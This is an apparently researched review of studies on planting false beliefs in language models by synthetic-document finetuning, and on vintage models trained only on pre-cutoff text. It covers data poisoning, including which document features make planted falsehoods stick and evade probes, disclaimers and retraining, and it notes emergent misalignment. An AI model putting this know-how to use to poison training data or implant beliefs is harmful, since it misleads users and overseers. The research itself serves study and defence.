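In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether planted claims are like ordinary knowledge or like a false sentence that a student memorises for an exam without it affecting anything else they think. They define belief depth as how much a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining, and they test it in three ways.

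- **Use in related tasks.** If a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it might write 450°F into the code for a smart oven, or raise its estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its ovens.
- **Robustness to challenge.** The researchers warn the model that its recent training contained a falsehood and tell it to reason from first principles. They also ask it to find the error in a passage that assumes the claim, and have a second model argue against the claim for four turns.
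- **Internal representation.** A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it processes a statement. After learning to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, the probe classifies the planted claim.

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, which they sorted by how badly each one conflicts with what the model already knew:

| Class | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
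|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None, because the model's training text is older |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts news reports but no basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | A technical error that a careful check would expose |
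| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

Researchers compared three ways of planting a claim in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. Prompting puts a persuasive statement of the claim in the model's instructions. Direct editing changes the numbers inside the model that link a subject to a fact. Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on 40,000 machine-written documents, such as articles and textbook passages, all written as if the claim were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

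| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | Synthetic document finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in related tasks | High | Low | High, but weaker for egregious claims |
| Robustness to challenge | Belief falls sharply | Low | High, except for some egregious claims |
| Ordinary truth probe | Mostly classifies the claim as true | Poor | Mostly classifies the claim as true, except for egregious claims |

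Direct editing was at a disadvantage because it works on single-sentence facts, so the researchers had to break each multi-paragraph story into pieces. The edits often planted one consequence of a claim without the others.

Prompting got models to use a claim but not to defend it. Sutradhar and Roger saw something similar in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. When the original model went along with a false claim in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as its source. After synthetic document finetuning, a model has no such source to cite, and it presents the claim as its own knowledge. Slocum and colleagues found that claims planted using only English documents were just as strong when they asked about them in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

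The internal evidence is harder to interpret because two tools gave conflicting results. The ordinary probe classified most of the false claims in the prompt as true, even though the model abandoned them when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and found that "false", "wrong" and similar words appeared more when the original model had a false claim in its prompt. The two teams used different models, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat one probe as a lie detector.

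Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and searched for any single internal signal that separated true claims from false ones on subjects the probe hadn't seen. The probe caught most of the false claims but missed every one about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Even when the probe caught a false claim, the model may not have represented it as false. The machine-written documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected those instead.

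### Why plausible falsehoods survived scrutiny

Warning a finetuned model that it had learned something false lowered its belief only slightly. In debates, models often argued back and cited supporting details from the planted story.

Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce belief in planted claims either. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, and had it look for contradictions. They tried four ways of lengthening the reasoning, to as much as about 1,200 tokens. The model switched between accepting and rejecting a claim partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still ended with 450°F.

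A likely reason is that the model can check a claim only against other things it has learned. Few other facts depend on whether a golfer turned down an offer, and the planted documents supply a background story that supports the claim. Longer reasoning draws on the same planted material, so it doesn't provide an independent check. The law of gravity, by contrast, affects orbits, tides and many worked physics problems, so the model has learned plenty that conflicts with a false version. The results fit this explanation. The higher the probability the original model assigned to a false claim, the more firmly the claim took hold, and this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

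Another reason, Slocum and colleagues suggest, is that developers haven't trained reasoning models to question their existing beliefs. If so, future training could change the result. Size alone doesn't seem to help. Among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones held the planted claims at least as firmly as the smaller ones.

Planted claims that contradicted basic knowledge were brittle. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the error when asked to criticise a passage that stated the law. The model had retained the true law, and the form of the question determined which one it used.

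### Consistent documents and credible sources

Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to find out what made them effective. Belief rose substantially when the documents agreed with the planted story and stated it clearly. Making them look more realistic mattered much less. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

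The researchers put a notice at the top of each document stating that it was synthetic and false. This weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had almost no effect on its belief in the others, although it could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked about them.

These results are surprising because earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) suggests that models learn during training to trust reliable-looking documents more than unreliable-looking ones. But the two findings may be compatible. In Slocum's experiments, all the planted documents on a subject supported the same claim, so a model couldn't improve its predictions by working out which of them to trust. It could do so if reliable and unreliable sources contradicted each other and one kind repeatedly turned out to be right. This explanation would also fit the results of Schuster and colleagues,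 whose models favoured governments and newspapers when documents supplied with a question disagreed.

A press that prints one official account everywhere is closer to Slocum's corpus. If the same result holds for such a press, a model would not need to see the account in prestigious newspapers to learn it.

Variety had a different effect from consistency. With the total fixed at 40,000, more varied documents hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but they made it use the claim much more in related tasks. A falsehood that appears in recipes, textbooks and news reports becomes connected to more of what the model has learned than one that appears in 40,000 paraphrases.

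### How belief shifts with the share of false text

Real corpora usually contain both true and false statements about a subject. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the proportions of the two in *Layer of Truth*. They continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text that contained only statements about 52 subjects, such as the capital of France and the atomic number of gold.

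| Share of statements that were false | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, and about 64% at most |

Ambiguous answers typically stayed between 25 and 35%, so the false text mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones rather than making answers more ambiguous. When half the statements were false, right answers must still have been at least about as common as wrong ones. The models' earlier pretraining probably made them somewhat resistant to the false statements.

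A model's preferences often hardly moved for a long time, then changed suddenly. Someone who tested the model before the change could wrongly conclude that the false text was harmless.

The percentages are shares of the text about the subject, not of the whole corpus, so an office could reach the highest one by falsifying only the reports of a famine.

Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for familiar, concrete facts than for specialised ones, which is hard to reconcile with Slocum's finding that models resisted claims that contradict basic knowledge. The explanation may be that more knowledge depends on some basic facts than on others. A model can learn a wrong atomic number for gold without contradicting much else it has learned, whereas a wrong law of gravity would conflict with a lot.

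### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, asked whether a model that gives a false answer also makes wrong decisions. They trained eight models of 0.5 to 48 billion parameters on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Control models received true sentences in the same positions. All the models then played Guess the Capital, a game that never appeared in their training.

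In a round about France, a simple program has eight cards with the names of Paris, Berlin and six other cities. It asks the model seven times whether the capital of France is among four of these cities, listing a different four each time. The model answers from memory and never sees the cards. The program then picks the city that best fits the seven answers. For any two cities, exactly four of the lists include one but not the other, so one wrong answer can't change the result.

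Suppose that false training has left a model inconsistent, and it answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin:

| Question | Paris on the list? | Berlin on the list? | Madrid on the list? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | No |
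| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Paris, Berlin and Madrid each fit five of the seven answers. The program breaks the tie by how strongly the model favoured each answer, so it may well choose Madrid, which no training sentence named as the capital of France.

Tian and Rizoiu also questioned the models directly, by comparing the probabilities of the two capitals after the opening of a sentence. The falsely trained models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100% of these probes. In the game, however, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls did. Four of the eight models show the range:

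| Model | False answers to direct probes | False capital chosen in game, control → false training | Game accuracy, control → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. In its other new errors, it chose different wrong cities, like Madrid in the example. An auditor who looked only for the planted falsehood would have missed more than half of the new errors.

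The planted claims spread much less in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments than in Slocum's. Tian and Rizoiu repeated each falsehood in only five sentence patterns, and Slocum's results suggest that this lack of variety would limit the model's use of the falsehood elsewhere. The false capitals also contradict basic knowledge, and the corpus still contained some true statements about the same countries. Those true statements don't fully explain the limited spread, because the effect on the game stayed small in two tests without them, each run only once.

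A direct question can also make a model seem less affected by false training than it is. With half as many false statements, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Yet in the smallest model, those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which false training changed a correct choice into the false capital. In the next size up, they accounted for 12 of 18. Two honestly trained versions of the same model differed in this way in an average of only 3 rounds at the smallest size and 1.5 at the next.

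The probe did not detect this because it records only which capital the model prefers. In those cases, the smallest model still preferred the true capital, but its average preference had fallen from about 100 million to one, per token, to about 1.2 to one.

A model's correct answer to a direct question about a fact is therefore weak evidence that its judgment will be sound when it has to use that fact. A better check would measure how strongly the model prefers the correct answer and include tasks that depend on the fact.

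### The story without the number

Tian and Rizoiu repeated the comparison with real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said that 183 people had faced some form of legal action over the fires, and that 24 of them had been charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

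The researchers trained a Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text, three times each. They asked each trained model for 12 short pieces of writing about the fires, such as summaries and public briefings. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers presented arson arrests as fact, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Ten of the 12 requests didn't mention arson, and 13 of the 15 answers were responses to those ten.

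Only seven of the 15 answers that told the false story gave the figure of 183, so a search for the false number would have missed more than half of them. In one answer, police arrested 13 people for arson.

To find out which part of the posts caused the false arrest claims, the researchers wrote new passages that paired each number with each description. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to false arrest claims in 58.3% of answers when they gave the correct figure of 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but described charges led to none, so the wording caused the false claims almost regardless of the number.

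The false number also affected replies after the models had mostly stopped repeating it. As training continued, the number of replies in which models trained on the false posts said 183 people had been charged fell from 22 of 48 to 3. But these models still gave figures that were far too high, often 133. When the researchers used the replies to decide whether the number exceeded 50 or 100, wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The neutral models ended with 68 wrong decisions and the corrected ones with 48, so the false posts did not cause all of these errors.

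This experiment covers a single false story, and the three training runs varied from 2 to 8 false arrest claims in 12 answers. The difference from the controls is still clear, since no control run produced more than one.

### Retraining on the truth

The simplest remedy, further training on material that omits the falsehood, didn't work when Tian and Rizoiu tried it. They took Qwen models that had been trained on falsehoods about certain countries and trained them further on geography that left those countries out. False answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

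In one experiment, the researchers replaced every true statement about certain capitals with a false one, then retrained the models on the true statements. This repaired the models' direct answers, and they preferred the right capital in 96.4 to 100% of comparisons. In the game, however, their average accuracy was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a card at random.

The retraining made these decisions worse. Before it, the falsely trained models had chosen the right card in 81 to 94% of rounds. Models with an honest history scored 88.4% after the same retraining. The large drop therefore came from combining the false training with the retraining, since neither did this much harm alone.

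Only 25 of 825 rounds ended with the false capital, so the old falsehood hadn't returned. But the model's yes-or-no answers had become almost meaningless. It favoured "true" for 50.1% of the questions where that was right and 49.0% of those where it was wrong. Even when the true and false capitals implied the same answer, it was right only 39.1% of the time.

Tian and Rizoiu don't establish why this happened. The retraining used plain statements and included no questions about lists of cities, but the honestly trained models hadn't been trained on such questions either, and they answered them well.

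This result comes from one small model and three training runs. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, retraining lowered game accuracy only from 88.8% to 82.7%. In similar experiments with Llama and Gemma models, retraining also harmed the decisions of models trained on true statements, so the researchers couldn't attribute the harm to the earlier falsehoods. The experiment does show that a model can give corrected answers and still make bad decisions, so anyone who corrects a model needs to test both.

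### Side effects of training against a model's beliefs

Training a model to assert something it still represents as false may change its behaviour on other subjects. Earlier researchers found that training a model on harmful material in one narrow field, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave harmfully elsewhere, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect with wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport.

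The researchers sorted wrong answers into five grades, from nearly correct to absurd, and trained Qwen3.6-27B on each grade. When the training answers were in mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst, with little loss of general ability. The trained models wrote wrong answers, but in multiple-choice tests they still assigned higher probability to the right ones.

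In a second experiment, they changed the outcome of one recent event at a time, for 12 events. Some training examples came from a model that was told to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. Others came from a model that was given a coherent account of a world in which the outcome was true. The coherent account caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and it usually left the trained model treating the false outcome as true. The more strongly a model still represented the real outcome after training, the more misaligned it tended to be. This correlation covers only 12 events and has one clear exception, so it supports the idea that the inconsistency causes the misalignment but doesn't prove it.

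If the idea is right, a falsehood that fits into a consistent story is harder to detect, because the model produces a better defense of it and the falsehood causes fewer strange side effects that might alert somebody. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that, to a model, a true update that contradicts what it has learned looks the same as a false one. A model trained on text from a controlled press might therefore respond badly to training on true information, although their experiments didn't test that case.

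Sutradhar and Roger found that deeply planting a single false claim in a model through synthetic document finetuning weakened its ability to tell real things from invented ones, although its scores on three standard tests of ability didn't noticeably change.

### Falsehoods met throughout pretraining

In all these experiments, a model first learned from a broad corpus and was then trained on the falsehood in a short, concentrated phase. If a model were trained on a controlled press, the falsehood would be scattered through the rest of its training data from the beginning.

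Finetuning on a narrow subject can itself leave traces in a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 finetuned models, 20 of them with planted false claims. The researchers compared each model's internal activity before and after finetuning, and could often tell what the finetuning had been about, even from activity on unrelated web text. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed these traces. Slocum and colleagues did this, but their models still brought up the planted subject somewhat more often than the original models did. Some of the effects these studies measure may therefore come from the finetuning rather than the falsehood.

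The planted claims were also mostly separate facts. Slocum and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to large systems of connected beliefs or to beliefs about values, and an ideology contains both.

The order of learning probably matters most. Belief in the inverse cube law was brittle because the model had already learned correct physics from millions of other documents, and the false capitals failed to control the game partly because the models had once learned the true ones. A model whose whole corpus agreed with the falsehood would have no such earlier knowledge, so claims that look egregious in these experiments might be as stable as anything else it learned. Retraining might also work differently, since there would be no knowledge of the truth to revive. To find out, researchers would have to train capable models from scratch on corpora that differ only in the falsehood.

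## Experiments with models that have a known gap

Nobody has yet trained a capable model from scratch on a falsified press, but several teams have trained vintage models on text from before a fixed cutoff date. The experimenters know what the training data can't include and how events turned out. If a model with a 1913 cutoff predicts a general war in Europe, the prediction must be based on what people had written by 1913. The corpus omits later events but doesn't distort them, since nobody in 1913 could falsify reports of a war that hadn't started.

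A vintage model has no later knowledge to suppress. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain year would cost less than training a vintage one, but it often fails. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions whose answers depend on a later event without mentioning it. Given a plain instruction, GPT-4o chose the answer that fitted the cutoff 50.5% of the time. Telling it to think step by step cut this to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. The success rate rose to 66.4% when the model first restated its cutoff and recalled relevant facts with their dates.

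### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released the largest vintage model they knew of at the time. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a second model on modern web text, using the same design and the same amount of computation, so that differences between the two would come from the text.

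The twin did better on standard tests of knowledge, but many of the questions would have made no sense in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the difference. The two models performed similarly on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the difference comes from badly scanned pages and the subjects old books cover.

Modern people wrote those tests, however, and their questions cover what modern text covers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) took its questions and answers from English texts published between 1831 and 1930, and checked whether each model gave the period answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie was right 44.0% of the time and its twin 34.1%. So the twin has a gap as well. The web has plenty of text about the nineteenth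 century, but presumably most of it was written with hindsight.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could learn to program, although digital computers didn't exist when their training text was written. They showed the models some Python functions, then gave them 100 attempts at each problem in a set. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones, whose training text includes code, but improved slowly with size. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples.

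In one problem, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. To write the decoder, talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues say this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. They may be right, but talkie had 100 attempts, and a model that writes the right program only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of producing it at least once in that many tries.

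talkie doesn't seem to know where its own knowledge ends. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes Duvenaud as saying that, as far as the team can tell, the model can't work out its own cutoff date. That makes it harder for the model to recognise which questions it should decline. It was also confident that sound films would never replace silent ones, although Hollywood had largely switched to sound by 1930. One possible reason is that much of a vintage corpus is a good deal older than its cutoff, so the opinions in it are too.

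Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't appear to have come out. In September, they still described it on their website as a future step, and the tests that Underwood and colleagues published that month used the 13-billion-parameter version.

### Surprise at later events

A vintage model's surprise at a later event is the penalty used in pretraining, calculated for a description of that event and expressed in bits per byte:

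$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

An English letter normally takes one byte. If a 100-letter description has a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte, the model gave it a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰. Raising the surprise to 1.4 makes the description about a million times less probable.

Levine and colleagues calculated talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature on what happened on each day of the year. Surprise was higher for events after the cutoff, rising especially for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar pattern with TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model with a 1913 cutoff, and 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. In the vintage models they tested, surprise began to rise shortly before the models' cutoffs and stayed higher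 afterwards. It stayed roughly flat in Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model.

This confirms that the gap is real, but it is weak evidence of which events the models would have predicted. A description can be improbable because the event was hard to foresee or just because it contains an unfamiliar word. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, measured the effect of vocabulary with Polish models trained on text from 1800 to 1918. For the largest model, the surprisal of words from after 1918 was about 3.1 bits per byte higher than that of words from the period in matching contexts. A vintage model might therefore assign a low probability to a report of the first television broadcast mainly because of the word "television".

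A model's surprise at an event also depends on which records its training corpus includes. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a 983-million-parameter model on 12,262 Chinese books selected as written before 1840, then measured its surprise at histories that scholars compiled later. The model's surprise relative to a modern model's was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, but it began rising well before 1840. The court chronicles that make up most of the corpus's later material stop in 1820, because officials didn't compile the chronicle for the next reign until 1856.

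Liu checked this explanation with smaller models. Adding the later court records to the corpus lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models began to differ at the 1820s, where the added records start. Liu concludes that the model's knowledge ends closer to 1820 than 1840. Any corpus with a fixed cutoff is likely to have this problem to some degree, because people keep writing about an event for decades after it happens.

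### How later knowledge gets in

Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about events before and after their cutoffs. To count as recalling an event, a model had to give the right year and at least one correct detail that wasn't in the question.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 34.5% |
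| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 6.2% |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | not tested |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | 5.6% |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 (intended) | 0.98 billion | 1.28 billion characters | not tested |

They found few leaks. No model recalled more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff, or 0.9% if the year didn't have to be right. For TypewriterLM, 0.1% is one event out of 1,168. But that model recalled only about one in sixteen of the events before its cutoff, so its corpus may contain fifteen or more leaked events it can't recall for every one it can.

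Levine and colleagues publish an example of a leak. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his New Deal laws. (Their caption attributes the answer to the 13-billion-parameter model, but their text attributes it to an earlier, smaller version.) The larger model has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The team had used a program to filter out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but some got through. Leaks typically come from modern documents with the wrong date and old books with a later editor's introduction or footnotes.

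A leaked fact can pass for a forecast. Futurism reports that talkie told one user that another world war would break out in 1936. This would be impressive foresight from a model that knew nothing about the real one. (It also predicted that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999.)

Wrong or missing dates in library records often let later texts into the training data. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to volumes in long-running series, which the catalogue had dated by the year the series began. The Chinese collections that Liu used have no publication dates, so for an earlier model Liu dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. That method assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus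 contained twentieth-century material but hardly anything from 1644 to 1840, the last period it was supposed to cover.

Liu then had a language model date most of the books from their titles and opening text, and deleted passages with known signs of a later date. A search for other signs still found at least four books from after 1840 and, in a medical classic, 2,741 editor's notes from 1924. Neither the surprise measurements nor any of Liu's other tests of the model revealed this material, so a model can pass such tests even when its corpus contains later text.

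Stricter filters risk deleting genuine old text. Kocur's sources include a 1908 report of a loan to be repaid by 1968, and an encyclopedia in which scanning software misread the year 1289 as 1989. "Stalin" appears in the 1914 press as an ordinary surname.

Scanning errors make training less efficient. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer software based on language models reads old print more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which creates more leaks.

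Cleaning can also remove evidence. Kocur's program deleted lines in which too few of the words were alphabetic. These were about a tenth of all lines but contained 52% of the digits. Many of these lines came from tables and price lists, which might let a careful reader catch a false account of a harvest.

Post-training can bring in modern habits even if the corpus is clean. To teach talkie to hold a conversation, Levine and colleagues started with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias from before 1931. But they then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to rate talkie's answers, and trained talkie further on conversations with another modern model. After this process, a smaller version answered in bulleted lists like a modern chatbot. Post-training also raised talkie's recall of the earlier events from 2.9% to 34.5%. Most of that increase probably comes from learning how to answer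 a question, but it's hard to be sure because the training used modern models.

Luo and colleagues took more care, limiting every answer they used to train TypewriterLM to common function words and words from a passage written before 1913. Their model followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, which was trained on answers that a modern model wrote without this restriction. So it seems possible to avoid this kind of leak without losing much ability to follow instructions, at least in models this small.

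### Filling a gap from scattered hints

Models can sometimes infer a fact that no document in their training text states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues further trained a model on the distances from a city known only by a code number to various famous cities. Afterwards the model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

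The hints in this experiment were strong, because a place's distances from two cities narrow its location to at most two spots on the map, and a third distance normally identifies the right one. Other models in the study learned from single coin tosses whether a coin was biased, or worked out a mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs. But the method was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated patterns.

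A model needs to have the answer available as a possibility, as well as text that narrows it down. The model in this experiment had already been trained on a great deal of text about Paris and only had to link the city to the code number. Similarly, a model trained on accounts of other famines could identify an unreported one from its effects, but it would find it much harder to identify something that nobody had yet described.

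### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces that Einstein later used were both in print by 1911, but nobody had combined them into a theory of gravity.

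Michael Hla tried an earlier version of this test with GPT-1900, in a project called Machina Mirabilis. The model's training data ends before quantum theory and both theories of relativity. In *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla describes giving the model evidence of the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay, which nineteenth-century physics could not explain. Hla then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason about why its physics failed. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test, and a later version scored higher.

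Even a high score would be hard to interpret. Physicists in 1900 weren't given a short list of the observations that would overturn their theories, so selecting the evidence for the model already solves part of the problem. If the training also rewards answers for resembling the modern explanation, it can give the model some of the knowledge that the cutoff was meant to exclude. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model was also trained on some text from after 1900, and Hla trained a separate series of models without it. Another of Hla's models, *GPT-1905*, has a later cutoff, but it still falls just before special relativity, so the model can't be used for the 1911 test either.

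TypewriterLM's cutoff of 1913 is about right, but the model is too weak for a failure to mean much. Luo and colleagues found that it correctly answered 27.9% of a set of difficult grade-school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. talkie scored 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller modern model, scored 51.6%. TypewriterLM was also trained only on English text, and Einstein published in German.

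Some researchers argue that no amount of extra capability would be enough. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises Zahavy's argument in *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026). Language models can perform induction, which finds a general rule in many examples, and deduction, which works out what follows from a rule. Zahavy thinks Einstein needed abduction, the invention of a new assumption that would explain a puzzling result. Einstein imagined what a person falling in an elevator would feel, and arrived at the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration can't be told apart locally. He did this without a decisive failure of Newton's physics to prompt him. On this account, a language model can't make the same jump because it has never felt anything fall.

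Critics have replied that the jump doesn't require a body. Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached the same equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. The theory can therefore be reached without imagining a fall, but Feynman's route wouldn't help a model with a 1911 cutoff, because quantum field theory didn't exist yet. Farmer suggests that the equivalence principle may be a special kind of abduction, in which someone recognises that two separately developed ideas are the same. A model that compares many texts might be good at that.

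Balani and Panda cite Planck's 1900 work as a counterexample to Zahavy. Classical physics implied that a hot body should radiate an infinite amount of energy. Planck avoided this result by assuming that matter exchanges energy only in fixed amounts, and he needed no bodily experience to do so. But Balani and Panda think current language models can't do what Planck did. In their view, a thinker abandons a basic rule only when being wrong has real physical consequences, and errors have no such consequences for a model whose parameters are fixed. As support, they cite results in which models' answers stayed about as varied when the problems got harder, even though accuracy fell from 100% to 17%.

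Those results show that the models didn't become less certain when they should have. This calibration failure doesn't show that they can't invent a hypothesis. Errors can also have consequences for a model in a different sense, since reinforcement learning changes its parameters when its answers do badly. Planck may be a poor example too, because *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes his early radiation formula as an equation that fitted the data without an underlying principle, which sounds a lot like induction.

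Shalyt and colleagues are more worried about the ability to ask the right question. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, and place general relativity in the third group. They find examples of AI contributing to the first two but none so far for the third, which doesn't prove that such a contribution is impossible.

Hassabis's choice of year also makes the test easier than the debate suggests. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a model trained on German physics up to 1911 could have learned it directly. The model would still have to find the mathematics that turned the principle into a full theory. A cutoff of 1906 would be a better test of Zahavy's argument. It would also help answer an objection that Balani and Panda take from Floridi and colleagues, that a model may only seem to invent explanations because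 its corpus already contains them. If the corpus really ends before anyone had the idea, the model can't have copied it.

### Moral and social questions

Researchers could also use vintage models to study how far a learner's values depend on its corpus, and whether it can reason its way past those values. They have measured very little of this so far. Underwood and colleagues come closest, with questions to be answered as a particular kind of writer would. One is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, as the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have answered in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had taken the lead. A wrong alternative, from a colonial government report of 1882, credits Macaulay.

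On questions that ask for a passage to fit a particular context like this, talkie gave the real answer the highest probability 24.9% of the time. Its modern twin did so 13.6% of the time, and a modern model with 72 billion parameters 8.8%. Each question has three to seven wrong alternatives, so if there is one right answer, guessing would be right between 12.5% and 25% of the time. The modern models may have scored so low because some of the alternatives come from recent writing, to which they give higher probability. When the models wrote their own answers instead, commercial models did better than the vintage ones, though none was fully convincing.

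These scores mix a writer's opinions with his style, and they measure whether a model can adopt a viewpoint on request, not how it responds when nobody assigns it one. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their period, including antisemitic statements, and Levine and colleagues warn that talkie's output can be offensive. In these warnings, they don't say how often this happens or whether the models also repeat the arguments people made against those prejudices at the time. Those arguments may be rare in the corpus. Underwood and colleagues had to search specially for books by women and for the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man.

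Leaked values are also harder to find than leaked facts. A model that mentions the United Nations was plainly trained on some text from after 1930, but a model whose answers favour votes for women might have learned this from the suffragists of 1910, from a misdated modern book or from a modern chatbot that rated its answers. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss leaked social values.

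Apparently no one has published a test of whether argument or new evidence changes a vintage model's moral views. Women's suffrage would suit such a test because some opponents made factual predictions, such as harm to family life. Researchers could show a model with a 1913 cutoff what happened in countries that later gave women the vote, then check whether it drops the prediction and whether it also changes its verdict on suffrage. They would need to start from a model that no modern chatbot had helped to train, and to compare the effect of true evidence with that of equally well-written false evidence. Otherwise they couldn't tell a model that weighs reasons from one that agrees with whatever it has just read.

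## Studies of state-controlled media in training text

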